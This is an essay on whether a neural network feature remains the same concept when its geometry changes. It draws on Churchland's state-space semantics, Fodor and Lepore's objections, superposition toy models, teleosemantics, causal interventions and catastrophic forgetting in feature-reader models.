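In work that began in the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a position in a network's space of possible activity, and that concepts close together in that space are similar in meaning. The underlying idea, as Townsend (2023) summarizes it in *Representation in Neural Networks*, is that the relations between a successfully trained network's internal states reflect relations in whatever the task is about. One of Churchland's illustrations is a space for faces, in which each dimension is a property such as nose width and similar faces lie near each other. The illustration has three dimensions, but Churchland thought the human version probably has at least twenty.

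Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, also philosophers, replied in 1992 that this only moves the problem. We must know that two people's concepts are in the same space before we can say they occupy the same position. That requires the dimensions to mean the same thing for both people, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing representations without reference to the dimensions of the spaces. On their account, points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own space. They show two networks the same m inputs and measure the distance between every pair of responses in each network's hidden layer. The correlation between the two resulting lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances measures how similar the networks' representations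 are. Rotating, reflecting or shifting either space leaves the distances unchanged, and the correlation also ignores overall scale. This method is close to comparing networks by WᵀW.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had three hidden units and received the samples in one of four numerical encodings, which they compared to the senses of different species. They trained five networks on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Across three of the encodings, the correlations were still above 0.8.

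The agreement across encodings is less impressive than it first appears. Before any training, two of the four encodings were almost perfectly correlated, and a third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. The fourth, which numbered the samples in order, was almost uncorrelated with the rest, and networks trained on it agreed somewhat less well with the others. All the networks also had to produce the same five answers, which by itself pushes them to separate the colors in similar ways.

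Neuroscientists now use the same approach to compare brains with computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that comparing activity directly would require matching the units of a model to the channels of a brain recording, a step that comparing distances avoids.

### Applying the distance test to polytopes

Nobody seems to have used Laakso and Cottrell's test to decide whether a feature is still the same after a reconfiguration, but the calculation is easy. If five features each have their own dimension and an arrow of length 1, and each is activated alone at full strength, all ten distances between the responses are 1.41. Correlation is undefined for a list of identical numbers, so the test gives no answer.

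If we add a blank input, in which every feature is absent, the correlation between the dedicated arrangement and the pentagon is 0.65. For the four old features in the change from a square to a pentagon, the correlation is 0.71 without the blank input. Both are lower than the correlations for the color networks, but the method has no threshold for deciding that two concepts are the same. The result also depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter chooses, since adding one blank input changed it from no answer to 0.65.

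The test can also miss changes that matter. If we double the length of every arrow in the toy model, all the distances double and the correlation is 1. But the network now applies the doubled arrows twice, once to write the feature and once to read it, so with no bias a dedicated feature with the value 1 gives an output of 4. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue more broadly that such comparisons in neuroscience and AI can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms at work.

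A weaker standard would tolerate more rearrangement. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) move from exact distances toward the topology of the responses, roughly, which ones are neighbors. By such a standard, a square's ring of four features might survive when a fifth is inserted to make a pentagon. But a feature that starts with its own dimension belongs to no ring. If all five features start that way, they are all equally far apart, so the pentagon creates neighbors where there were none.

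### Which objections apply to the pentagon

Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's work as a decisive answer to the 1992 challenge. Fodor and Lepore disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), and most of their objections also apply to polytopes.

Their question about what the dimensions mean is the exception. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) points out that Fodor and Lepore had in mind a space whose dimensions stand for properties, such as blueness or height. The axes of the toy model's hidden layer don't stand for anything, and they don't need to, because we can rotate them freely without affecting the output.

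However, Fodor and Lepore had anticipated this kind of reply. They asked why, if causal links to the world give the dimensions their meaning, such links shouldn't give every concept its meaning. Positions in the space would then contribute nothing to meaning. The same argument applies to the toy model. The arrow W_3 represents x_3 because x_3 makes the hidden layer move along it, whatever the arrow's angle to the others.

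They also argued that similarity can't replace identity. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect matters depends on the purpose. A cat resembles a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard resembles an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat doesn't resemble an explosion. Training can produce chains like this, since WᵀW may barely change from one step to the next and still be completely different at the end. If "similar enough" meant "the same concept", the first and last features would be both the same concept and different concepts.

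Whether two features count as similar also depends on which property is compared. A feature in the cube and one in the antiprism are alike in dimensionality but not in their angles. Vector spaces offer a partial answer because we can state exactly which similarity we mean and measure it, but measuring a similarity doesn't establish that it preserves a concept.

A further objection concerns holism, the view that a concept's meaning depends on all the thinker's other concepts. Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people who have the same idea of Nebraska, except that one has heard of Guadalajara and believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from it. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences the two ideas can have and still be similar. The corresponding case in the toy model is a new feature that changes the rows of all the old ones.

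The geometry allows a better reply than the philosophers had. Features in different groups don't overlap, so a new feature changes only the rows of its own group. The holism is real but confined to each group, at least in networks that divide their features as neatly as the toy model does.

The hardest objection to answer is that Churchland confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, the dimensions are neurons and the points are patterns of activity, while in a semantic space, the dimensions are properties and the points are concepts. Fodor and Lepore argued that two brains could match perfectly in neural space without matching in semantic space, and that anyone who infers one match from the other must justify the inference.

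In the pentagon, the angle between two features doesn't show how similar their meanings are. Suppose the features are independent, equally frequent and equally important. Then features 1 and 2 have no more in common than features 1 and 3, but one pair may be 72 degrees apart and the other 144, and another training run could reverse this. Judging similarity by closeness would therefore pick out different pairs in each network, even though none of the features are alike.

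In *Anxiety about the internal*, Anne Jaap Jacobson gives a related reason why similarity among neural responses does not amount to meaning. A belief or a desire has conditions under which it is true or satisfied, and a mere resemblance does not. A reader of that essay suggested that resemblance could still make a representation more or less accurate, as a model airplane can be, if the representation has a definite target. In the toy model, the target is the input value the network is trained to recover, and the angles in a pentagon don't supply a target.

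### When position is part of the content

Churchland's defenders can reply that neural and semantic space sometimes correspond, and not by accident. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. The first is that a network can save space by storing unrelated features in the same dimensions if they rarely come up together, as with marine biology and abstract algebra. The second is that the features are related. The days of the week may lie in a shared plane because the network needs their order.

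Townsend's experiments, which extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of networks, support a distinction of this kind. In networks that recognized faces, the relations between categories varied from one network to another and may have been artificial rather than based on any intuitive similarity between faces. Networks that categorized colors developed consistent structures that also matched human judgments about how colors are related. Relative position seems to be a better guide to content when the subject matter has a structure that the task uses.

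We can test which kind of case we have by swapping two features' positions. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle and finds the next day by turning a seventh of the way around, about 51 degrees. If we swap Monday and Thursday, along with their readers, the network will give Friday as the day after Monday, so the positions were part of how it represented the week. If we instead swap two independent features at the corners of a pentagon in the toy model, along with their readers, every output will be as accurate as before, because nothing in that model depends on which features are adjacent.

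Correlations in the data influence which features end up opposite each other, so the angle between two features can carry information about the data. But the toy model has no later stage that uses this information. Its angles affect how much features interfere with one another, and therefore how accurately the network recovers them, but they aren't part of what any feature represents.

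## Is it the same concept if it still reports the same thing?

If the angles in a pentagon matter only through their effect on accuracy, we can ignore them and check accuracy directly. On the functional criterion, a feature is the same concept before and after a change if it responds to the same inputs and the network recovers it with the same values. In the toy model, this means comparing the output x'_i with the input x_i in each arrangement, without asking how the hidden layer produced the output. This test is narrower than the ones philosophers usually apply. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that many accounts tie what a state represents to both its upstream causes and its downstream effects.

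The criterion handles several easy cases well. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every output unchanged, so every concept survives. A feature that the network drops doesn't survive, even though it keeps its input number. Elhage and colleagues produced such a case with five features, each active 5% of the time, whose arrows formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rare enough, its arrow shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

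Features that merge also fail the test. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features that share one dimension in a network without biases. If both features are important and frequently active, their arrows can end up pointing the same way, each with a length of about 0.71. Each output is then (x_1 + x_2)/2. There are still two features and two outputs, but we can't recover the value of either feature from the outputs.

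### One feature at a time

The pentagon is a harder case. Chen and colleagues calculated the best arrow lengths and biases for data with exactly one active feature per input, the limit of extreme sparsity. The best square has arrows of length 1 and no bias. The best pentagon has arrows of length 1.17046 and a bias of −0.28230, and the best hexagon has arrows of length 1.32053 and a bias of −0.61814.

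If a feature has the value x and nothing else is active, a dedicated dimension and the square both return exactly x. The pentagon returns

max(0, 1.370x − 0.282)

because the network multiplies x by the squared length of the arrow and then adds the bias. Each of the feature's two neighbors, which should read 0, returns max(0, 0.423x − 0.282).

| True value x | Dedicated dimension or square | Pentagon | Each neighbor in the pentagon | Hexagon | Each neighbor in the hexagon |
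|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

In the pentagon, a feature with a value below 0.206 produces no reading. From 0.206 to 0.763 the reading is too low, and above 0.763 it is too high. Once the value passes 0.667, the feature's neighbors start to produce false readings. In the hexagon, the minimum value that produces a reading rises to 0.354. The best bias balances false readings against the distortion of weak features.

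On these inputs, a strict functional criterion implies that a feature is still the same concept when it moves from its own dimension into an opposite pair, but not when it moves into a pentagon. Under the direction-based criterion, both moves change the concept.

However, whether x can be recovered from the pentagon depends on the decoder. When only one feature is active, the hidden layer holds a point on that feature's arrow, 1.17x from the origin. A decoder that identified the arrow and divided the distance by 1.17 would recover x exactly, even when x is 0.1. The hidden layer has therefore lost no information, and all the errors in the table come from the network's own readout. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition allows any decoder, which suits the question of what information a layer holds. But the network's own readout seems a better test of whether the network still has a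 concept, because the network can't use a decoder it doesn't contain.

### Two features at once

Suppose features 1 and 2 are neighbors in the pentagon and both have the value 1. Each adds 0.42 to the other's reading, so both readings are 1.37 + 0.42 − 0.28 = 1.51. The network detects both features, but both readings are about 50% too high.

Features 1 and 3 are not neighbors. If both have the value 1, each subtracts 1.11 from the other's reading, which leaves both at 1.37 − 1.11 − 0.28 = −0.02, and the ReLU turns this into 0. Feature 2 is absent, but it sits between them and gains 0.42 from each, so it reads 0.42 + 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.56 and is the only feature that appears in the output.

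A better decoder couldn't correct this mistake. In a regular pentagon, W_1 + W_3 equals 0.618 times W_2, so features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same hidden-layer values as feature 2 alone at 0.618. A decoder that assumed the fewest active features would always choose feature 2.

When two features in the square are active together, both read correctly if they are at right angles, but opposite features cancel, and the weaker one reads 0. The square is therefore equivalent to a set of dedicated dimensions only if opposite features are never active at the same time.

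These results are somewhat less extreme when features are only partly active. Suppose features 1 and 3 are the only active features, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In the pentagon, feature 1 then reads 0 about 61% of the time, compared with 21% when it is active alone. In the square, a feature reads 0 half the time if its opposite is the only other active feature.

### Who sits next to whom

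Whether two features inflate or erase each other depends on whether they are neighbors in the pentagon. Any two features are neighbors in 6 of the 12 possible orders. If the five features are independent and equally common and important, the order is arbitrary, so one network could overstate features 1 and 3 when both are active, while another with the same loss could miss both.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues measured how much this order varies. They trained networks to sort synthetic inputs into classes, with fewer hidden dimensions than classes, and compared the arrangements that arose from different random starting weights. With independent inputs, the arrangements varied widely. When the inputs for certain pairs of classes occurred together, the networks placed those pairs at right angles, but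 the rest of the arrangement still varied. When every class tended to occur with the next one in a cycle, all the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement.

Which features end up next to each other is arbitrary only when the features are independent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features that always occurred in the same three pairs. At high sparsity, the features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, where they reinforce each other instead of canceling. Training thus tends to arrange features so that those that would cancel each other are seldom active together in the training data.

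When features are correlated, a neighbor's contribution can even improve a feature's reading. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks of the same form as the toy model to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in Wikipedia passages. The networks arranged the months in a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. The presence of "December" then raised the reading for "Christmas", which makes that reading more accurate in a passage that contains both words.

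This makes it harder to say whether the feature responds to the same inputs. When "Christmas" has its own dimension, its output depends only on whether the word is present. In the compressed arrangement, the output also depends on evidence from other words. The two outputs can be close on ordinary passages but differ on a passage about December shipping that never mentions Christmas. Prieto and colleagues point out that evidence from other words becomes less reliable when correlations in new data differ from those in the training data.

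### How often the errors occur

The pentagon handles single features fairly well and pairs badly, so its overall accuracy depends on how often features occur together. If features are independent, we can calculate how often an active feature occurs with at least one other.

| How often each feature is active | Pentagon: any of the other four also active | Pentagon: a non-neighbor also active | Square: the opposite feature also active |
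|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 50% | 93.75% | 75% | 50% |

The first figure, for example, is 1 − 0.95⁴. At 5% activity, a feature in the pentagon is usually active alone, and a non-neighbor is active and can interfere with it about one time in ten. At 50%, this rises to three times in four. In the pentagon's columns, the two rows have the same weights and differ only in their inputs.

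A network would not normally learn a pentagon from data this dense. In Elhage and colleagues' original five-feature experiment, even 20% activity was too high for a pentagon to form. But a trained network can receive denser inputs than it was trained on.

How we count also matters. At 5% activity, only 2.3% of all inputs have two or more of the five features active, which makes the failures look negligible. But when a given feature is active, at least one of the other four is also active 18.5% of the time. This second figure seems more relevant to whether the network can recognize the feature, because most inputs where the feature is inactive contain no active features at all.

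The structure of the loss explains why training doesn't remove these failures. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into separate terms for inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on. As sparsity approaches 1, the first two terms dominate, and the first only penalizes positive biases. So the pentagon's shape is mainly a solution for inputs with one active feature.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

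So far the inputs have come from a fixed distribution. An adversary can instead search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a large error. Elhage and colleagues limited each change to a tenth of the average input's length and measured the resulting errors in their toy models. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

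Row i of WᵀW gives the effect of each input on the reading of feature i. If the feature has a dedicated dimension, only a change to x_i can alter its reading, but if it shares a dimension, an attacker can combine small changes to several inputs that all move the reading in the same direction. Before the ReLU, an input change of length 1 can alter the reading by at most the length of that row, which is ‖W_i‖²/√D_i. This is 1 for a dedicated dimension, 1.41 for an opposite pair, 2.17 for Chen and colleagues' pentagon and 3.02 for their hexagon.

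In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated and extended the experiment using 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but under a stronger attack it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Some networks were also less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis did not explain the dip, but conjectured that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others. The row lengths above are consistent with this, since opposite pairs leave an attacker less to exploit than pentagons do.

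They also trained toy models on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. They suggest this may be because ordinary training minimizes average interference, while adversarial training minimizes the worst-case interference. The functional criterion is ambiguous in the same way, because "recovered with the same values" could mean on average or on every possible input. Features arranged in a pentagon come close to meeting the criterion on average but fall far short of it on some inputs.

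Stevinson and colleagues' results suggest that, in simple networks, only a dedicated dimension preserves a concept against every attack. When they gave each class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. However, they stress that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so in a larger network attacks could exploit other weaknesses even when a feature has its own dimension.

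In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in image classifiers and found that adversarial training sometimes increased it while making the networks more robust. The number rose on simple tasks when the networks had capacity to spare, and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Gorton and Lewis also found signs of reduced superposition in adversarially trained networks. Those networks classified ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, so their result may be compatible with the increase on simple tasks. Either way, the number of features per dimension is not a reliable guide to how robustly a large network recognizes any one feature.

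Requiring a network to resist every attack in order to keep a concept would also be too strict. People who mistake a wooden decoy for a duck still have the concept of a duck. Few trained networks resist all attacks, so few would have any concepts under this criterion.

### Judging only on the training inputs

A defender of the functional criterion could apply it only to the kinds of input the network was trained on. In Chen and colleagues' data, two features are never active together, so the erasures and phantom readings don't occur. Moving a feature from a dedicated dimension to an opposite pair then changes nothing, while moving it into a pentagon causes only the modest errors in the first table.

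This restriction has a reasonable motive. The toy model's weights are a compromise suited to certain data, so testing them on other data may seem unfair.

But the restriction hides an important difference. A network with dedicated dimensions reads pairs of features correctly even if its training data contained none, while networks that arrange features in a square or pentagon do not. Both kinds might score well in training, but only the network with dedicated dimensions has learned something about feature 1 that carries over when feature 3 is present. If someone could recognize a cup or a saucer alone, but neither when the two were together, we would doubt that they had the ordinary concept of either.

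The restriction also helps less when the training data is more realistic. When features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, pairs occur in training, so the erasures still count against the pentagon. Restricting the inputs removes them only in the extreme limit.

### Allowing a tolerance

Another response is to accept small errors. Prieto and colleagues build a tolerance into their definition of superposition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. They measure recovery by

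R_i² = 1 − (average squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i)

and count a feature as recoverable if R_i² is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the chosen tolerance. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average.

In Chen and colleagues' six-feature data, the network's readout recovers the square's four features perfectly. In the pentagon, it leaves about 5.4% of each represented feature's variance unexplained. A feature that moves from the square to the pentagon therefore remains the same concept under a tolerance of 10% but not 5%, and nothing in the network determines which tolerance to choose.

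The answer also changes with the data, even if the weights stay fixed. Suppose two independent features form an opposite pair, with arrows of length 1 and no bias. Each is active with probability p, and its value when active is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The unexplained share of each feature's variance is then 2p/(4 − 3p), which is 2.6% at 5% activity and 40% at 50%. If the features are only on or off, the share is p/(1 − p), which is 5.3% at 5% activity. With a tolerance of 5%, the pair would therefore pass if the features were graded and active 5% of the time, but fail if they were on-off and active equally often.

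If the five features in Chen and colleagues' pentagon become independent and each is active 5% of the time, the unexplained share roughly doubles, to about 11%. A network trained on such data would adjust its weights and do somewhat better. But if the network is unchanged and its inputs merely have more features active at once, it is more natural to say that it kept the concept and applied it less accurately than to say that it lost the concept.

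Because R² is an average, two arrangements could also have the same R² even though one produces rare, complete errors and the other produces constant, small ones. At 5% activity, a feature in an opposite pair is recovered exactly whenever its partner is absent, but it can vanish when its partner is present. A feature in the pentagon is recovered with a slight error almost every time.

A tolerance has one advantage over the similarity of angles. R² compares every arrangement with the same input value, x_i, so a long series of small changes can't drift past the limit unnoticed. But a gap between the output and x_i counts as an error only if the output is supposed to represent x_i, so using a tolerance already assumes an answer to what the feature represents.

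### Errors about the same content

The most ambitious response is that the pentagon's failures are mistakes about the same features, not signs of new concepts. When features 1 and 3 are present and the network's second output is 0.56, that output wrongly indicates that feature 2 is present. It still means feature 2, just as someone who mistakes a horse for a cow and says "cow" still means *cow*.

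To defend this, we need a theory of what makes something an error. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) review what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs or horses in poor light, and the person who sees the horse has made no mistake. A theory based only on causes or correlations therefore can't account for errors.

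The pentagon gives a numerical example of this problem. When feature 2 has its own dimension, its output responds only to x_2. In the pentagon, if x_2 is 0 and features 4 and 5 are absent, the output is positive whenever x_1 + x_3 exceeds 0.667. On a purely correlational theory, the output therefore now represents a different concept, something like "feature 2, or enough of features 1 and 3", and 0.56 is a correct report of that concept.

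Teleosemantic theories, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, avoid this result by appealing to proper function. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and its function depends on its history. In the classical versions, that history is mainly evolutionary. Such states exist because they helped earlier organisms respond successfully under normal conditions. A smoke alarm gets its function from its designer instead. Burnt toast can set it off, but this is a false alarm because the alarm's function is to signal fire.

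The ideas Landau and Keren apply to large models also fit the toy model. At every training step, the loss compares the second output with x_2, and the weights are adjusted to reduce the difference. If that history gives the output a function, the function is to indicate x_2. This function stays the same when the arrangement changes, so 0.56 is an error about feature 2. The zero output below 0.206 is also an error, because the loss penalizes it. Training keeps the negative bias despite this penalty because the bias prevents false readings elsewhere that would add more to the loss.

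This explains the case better than the correlational theory does, but the phrase "normal conditions" causes trouble. In the horse example, the mistake can be blamed on poor light. The pentagon misses weak features and gives small false readings in the same conditions that produced its weights, so its errors can't be blamed on abnormal conditions. A teleosemantic theory must therefore allow a state to fail at its function fairly often in normal conditions, so long as its successes explain why training kept it. The pentagon meets this standard on Chen and colleagues' data. It recovers about 95% of each represented feature's variance, and its total loss of 0.069 is well below the square's 0.111.

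Pairs of features raise the disjunction problem again in a new, subtler form. In Chen and colleagues' data, feature 2 is present only when every other feature is absent. The training history therefore fits two possible functions for the output equally well, "indicate feature 2" and "indicate feature 2 when it occurs alone". The second function doesn't cover inputs with two active features, so it is unclear whether a wrong reading on such an input counts as an error.

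If features sometimes occur together in training, even rarely, the loss penalizes a missed feature whether or not it occurs alone, which resolves the ambiguity in favor of the first function. The appeal to error is therefore stronger when the data includes such overlap, whereas the earlier response, restricting the inputs, protects the pentagon best when features never occur together.

Judging by function alone also counts too many cases as the same concept. In one of Chen and colleagues' pentagons, the sixth feature has no arrow, so x_6 has no effect on the hidden layer, and the sixth output is always that feature's average value. The loss still compares this output with x_6, so on the simplest reading the output's function is to indicate x_6. A decoder could infer from a hidden layer of all zeros that feature 6 is present, because exactly one feature is always active in this data, but the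 network's own readout doesn't do so. The network lacks the concept, rather than having it and misapplying it, because a function can settle what a representation is about only if there is a representation, and that requires at least some sensitivity to the feature.

The best version of the functional criterion therefore requires that the feature still serve the same function and that the network recover it well enough for its successes to explain why training keeps it. By this standard, a feature that moves from its own dimension into a pentagon remains the same concept but becomes less accurate, while a feature the network drops is no longer a concept. The second requirement is a matter of degree, but it doesn't make every inaccuracy a change of meaning.

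The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact physical copy of a person. On a strictly historical theory, this "Swampman" has no representations because nothing ever selected its internal states, a conclusion that may be hard to accept. Similarly, if random numbers happened to match the weights of a trained network whose features form a pentagon, the copy would give the same outputs for every input, so it would have the same concepts if outputs were the only criterion. On the historical theory, it would have no concepts, and its outputs could not be mistaken because they would have no function.

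Landau and Keren favor a less demanding account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On this view, Swampman has no settled representations at first but acquires them as it learns from success and failure. Functions can also come from design. The random copy would thus acquire its functions once further training began to correct its outputs, and a network whose weights a researcher chose by hand could have them from the start.

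Appealing to function settles the question almost too easily in the toy model. The experimenter pairs each output with one input and never changes the pairing, so a feature's function stays the same however its direction changes. Most features inside a language model have no such fixed pairing. The training loss compares the model's predictions with actual text and has no term for what an internal feature should indicate. Any function the feature has must come from what it contributes to those predictions, which depends on how later parts of the network use it.

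## Is it the same concept if the rest of the network uses it differently?

Later parts of a network can use a feature in new ways even if it still responds to the same inputs. This change matters under the causal-role criterion, which requires a feature to keep the same causes and effects inside the network. We can test the functional criterion by running the network and comparing its inputs and outputs, but to find out what a feature causes, we have to produce or remove it and see what else changes.

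### Copying a state from one run into another

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with a small circuit. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match, and B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 match. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 match.

They also describe a network of ReLU units that does the same computation. Two of its hidden units compute ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1), so both are 0 if the first two inputs match, and one is 1 if those inputs differ. Two more units do the same for A3 and A4. Later units combine these four so that the output is positive if exactly one pair of inputs differs, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 therefore corresponds to C = 1.

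If we suspect that the first two hidden units do the job of B1, we can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from one run into another.

1. Run the network on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The four hidden units hold 0, 0, 1, 0, and the output is positive.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 1, 1 and record the first two hidden units, which hold 1, 0.
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite the first two hidden units with 1, 0. The hidden units now hold 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 0.
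4. Make the matching change in the circuit. On the first input B2 is 0, so setting B1 to 0 as well gives C = 1, which corresponds to an output of 0.

The network and the circuit agree. There are 16 possible inputs, so we can choose the two runs in 256 ways. If the two systems agree for every choice, and also when we replace B2 or both variables, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it leaves out some of the network's details but still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues' circuit passes this test.

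Their second circuit shows why observation alone isn't enough. Its first intermediate variable also records whether A1 and A2 match, but its second variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. For every input, the two circuits have the same output and the same value for the first variable. But changing the first variable flips the output in the original circuit and has no effect on it in the second. So the variable passes the functional test in both circuits but has a causal role only in the original.

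Geiger and colleagues show, however, that we can turn the second circuit into the first by redefining its variables. What a variable causes therefore depends partly on how we divide up the system and which interventions we allow. They warn that if we allow too many ways of dividing the system, we may attribute too many representations to it.

### Adding and erasing a feature in a pentagon

When a feature has its own dimension, adding it at full strength to the hidden layer raises its reading by 1 and leaves the other readings unchanged. In the pentagon that Chen and colleagues analyzed, adding feature 1 also changes the other four readings, and it removes feature 3 from the output if feature 3 was present.

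Removing feature 1 can also mean two things: subtracting only what it contributed to the hidden layer, or erasing everything along its direction. The two are equivalent if the feature has its own dimension. In an opposite pair, erasing the direction also deletes the partner. In the pentagon, erasing it reduces the output for a fully active feature 3 from 1.09 to 0.19, even if feature 1 was absent all along. A researcher who saw this drop could wrongly conclude that recognizing feature 3 depends on feature 1.

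### When readers fall behind

In the toy model, the same vector writes a feature and reads it, so when the feature's direction changes, the way it is read changes too. Most networks read a layer with separate weights, which may not change to match. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* studies this mismatch in networks that lose the ability to do earlier tasks as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

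The study describes changes to a feature vector as combinations of rotation and scaling. Rotation can bring a feature closer to others, increasing their overlap. Scaling can shrink a feature, which reduces its capacity if it overlaps with others. The study's measure of capacity is the same as feature dimensionality. If one of two equally long features pointing in opposite directions shrinks to half its length, its share of the dimension falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and its partner's rises to 4/5.

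Either change can also cause readout misalignment, in which a reader no longer extracts the feature correctly because the feature has moved or changed length. If a feature with its own dimension rotates by 60 degrees and its reader doesn't change, the reading falls by half. The feature is still as easy to read as before, and retraining the reader would restore the reading.

The move from a square to a pentagon involves both problems. Suppose the arrows move into Chen and colleagues' pentagon, turned to fit the old square as closely as possible, while the square's four readers stay where they were. The readers still respond well to their own features, reading between 1.04 and 1.16. But the new feature lies 45 degrees from two of the old readers, so when it appears alone at full strength, both read 0.83, almost as high as if their own features were present. If the readers and biases adapt to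 the pentagon, these false readings fall to 0.14.

When five features are arranged as a regular pentagon, their vectors add up to zero, so any linear reader's responses to them also add up to zero. A reader that responds to feature 1 must therefore respond to at least one of the others too.

This is why, according to the study, later layers can recover from misalignment but cannot recover lost capacity. The claim is about linear readers. A nonlinear decoder can recover a lone feature in the pentagon exactly, so lost capacity limits how simply a later layer can read a feature but does not always destroy information.

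### Why learning a new task moves old features

The study's toy model, which the team calls the feature-reader model, shows where misalignment comes from. The hidden layer is a sum of feature vectors φ_i, each multiplied by how active the feature is, and a reader w turns the hidden layer into an answer. When the network trains on a new task, the average change in feature i's vector at each step is

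Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j Σ_ij − β_i) w

where η is the step size and w is the new task's reader. The alignment γ_j = w·φ_j measures how strongly that reader responds to feature j. Σ_ij is the average product of the activities of features i and j in the new data, and β_i is the average product of feature i's activity and the correct answer. The whole bracket is therefore the average of the network's error multiplied by feature i's activity.

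The vector can only move along w, and w moves along a weighted sum of the feature vectors. So the features and the current reader adapt to each other, but nothing adjusts the readers for earlier tasks.

Suppose a feature that is always fully active has the vector (1, 0), and the old task's reader is also (1, 0), so its output is 1. The new task's reader is (0.6, 0.8), so its output is 0.6, but the correct answer for the new task is −1. The error is 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves the feature to (0.904, −0.128), and the old reader's output falls from 1 to about 0.90.

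A feature is safest if the new task never activates it. The bracket is then zero and the vector stays where it is, unless the training method includes weight decay, which shrinks unused weights. A feature is under the most pressure to change when both tasks activate it but it indicates opposite answers in each. A feature that is active in the new task but carries no information about the answer is also at risk, because preserving its capacity doesn't help with that task.

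Adding readers makes the overlap and fading worse. Readers put no pressure on a feature at right angles to all of them, but p readers can leave as few as m − p of a layer's m dimensions for such features. The team tested this with 80 features in 20 dimensions, training on five tasks in turn with five readers for each. When all the tasks activated the same features but each task used different ones, adding readers increased both overlap and fading.

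Adding layers before the readers was also harmful. A feature's vector then depends on several layers of weights. These layers must stay coordinated to preserve the vector's direction, and a change in any one of them can shrink it. When the tasks shared features, deeper networks lost almost all of their old features' capacity. When the tasks shared no features, capacity fell only slightly, but performance on old tasks still suffered because the feature vectors had grown and the old readers no longer decoded them correctly.

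The team also separated the two kinds of loss by testing old tasks with their original readers and then with newly trained ones. The figures below give the drop in accuracy as a fraction of the original accuracy.

| Features shared between tasks | Their bearing on the answers | Loss with the old readers | Loss with new readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Same in both tasks | 0.21 | Near 0 |
| Half | Unrelated | 0.26 | 0.12 |
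| All | Opposite | 0.33 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the features were intact and had only grown longer, so new readers recovered almost all of the loss. In the last row, they recovered only about half, even though the features' lengths and capacities had increased. The team concluded that training had packed the features into a new arrangement that changed how they interfered with one another. Retraining a reader therefore doesn't always repair the damage, and a feature's capacity alone isn't enough to tell whether it will.

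### A vision network that learned five tasks

To look for the same processes in a more realistic network, the team trained a small vision transformer on Split CIFAR-10, a benchmark that divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. The network learned to tell dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, horses from birds, frogs from deer, and finally airplanes from ships. Each task had its own output layer. The team tracked features across the five stages with a crosscoder, a tool for finding features shared by several versions of a network.

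For each task, researchers tracked the five features that mattered most to the network's answers. These features stayed active during later tasks, but accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. Their overlap with other features changed little, while their vectors became shorter.

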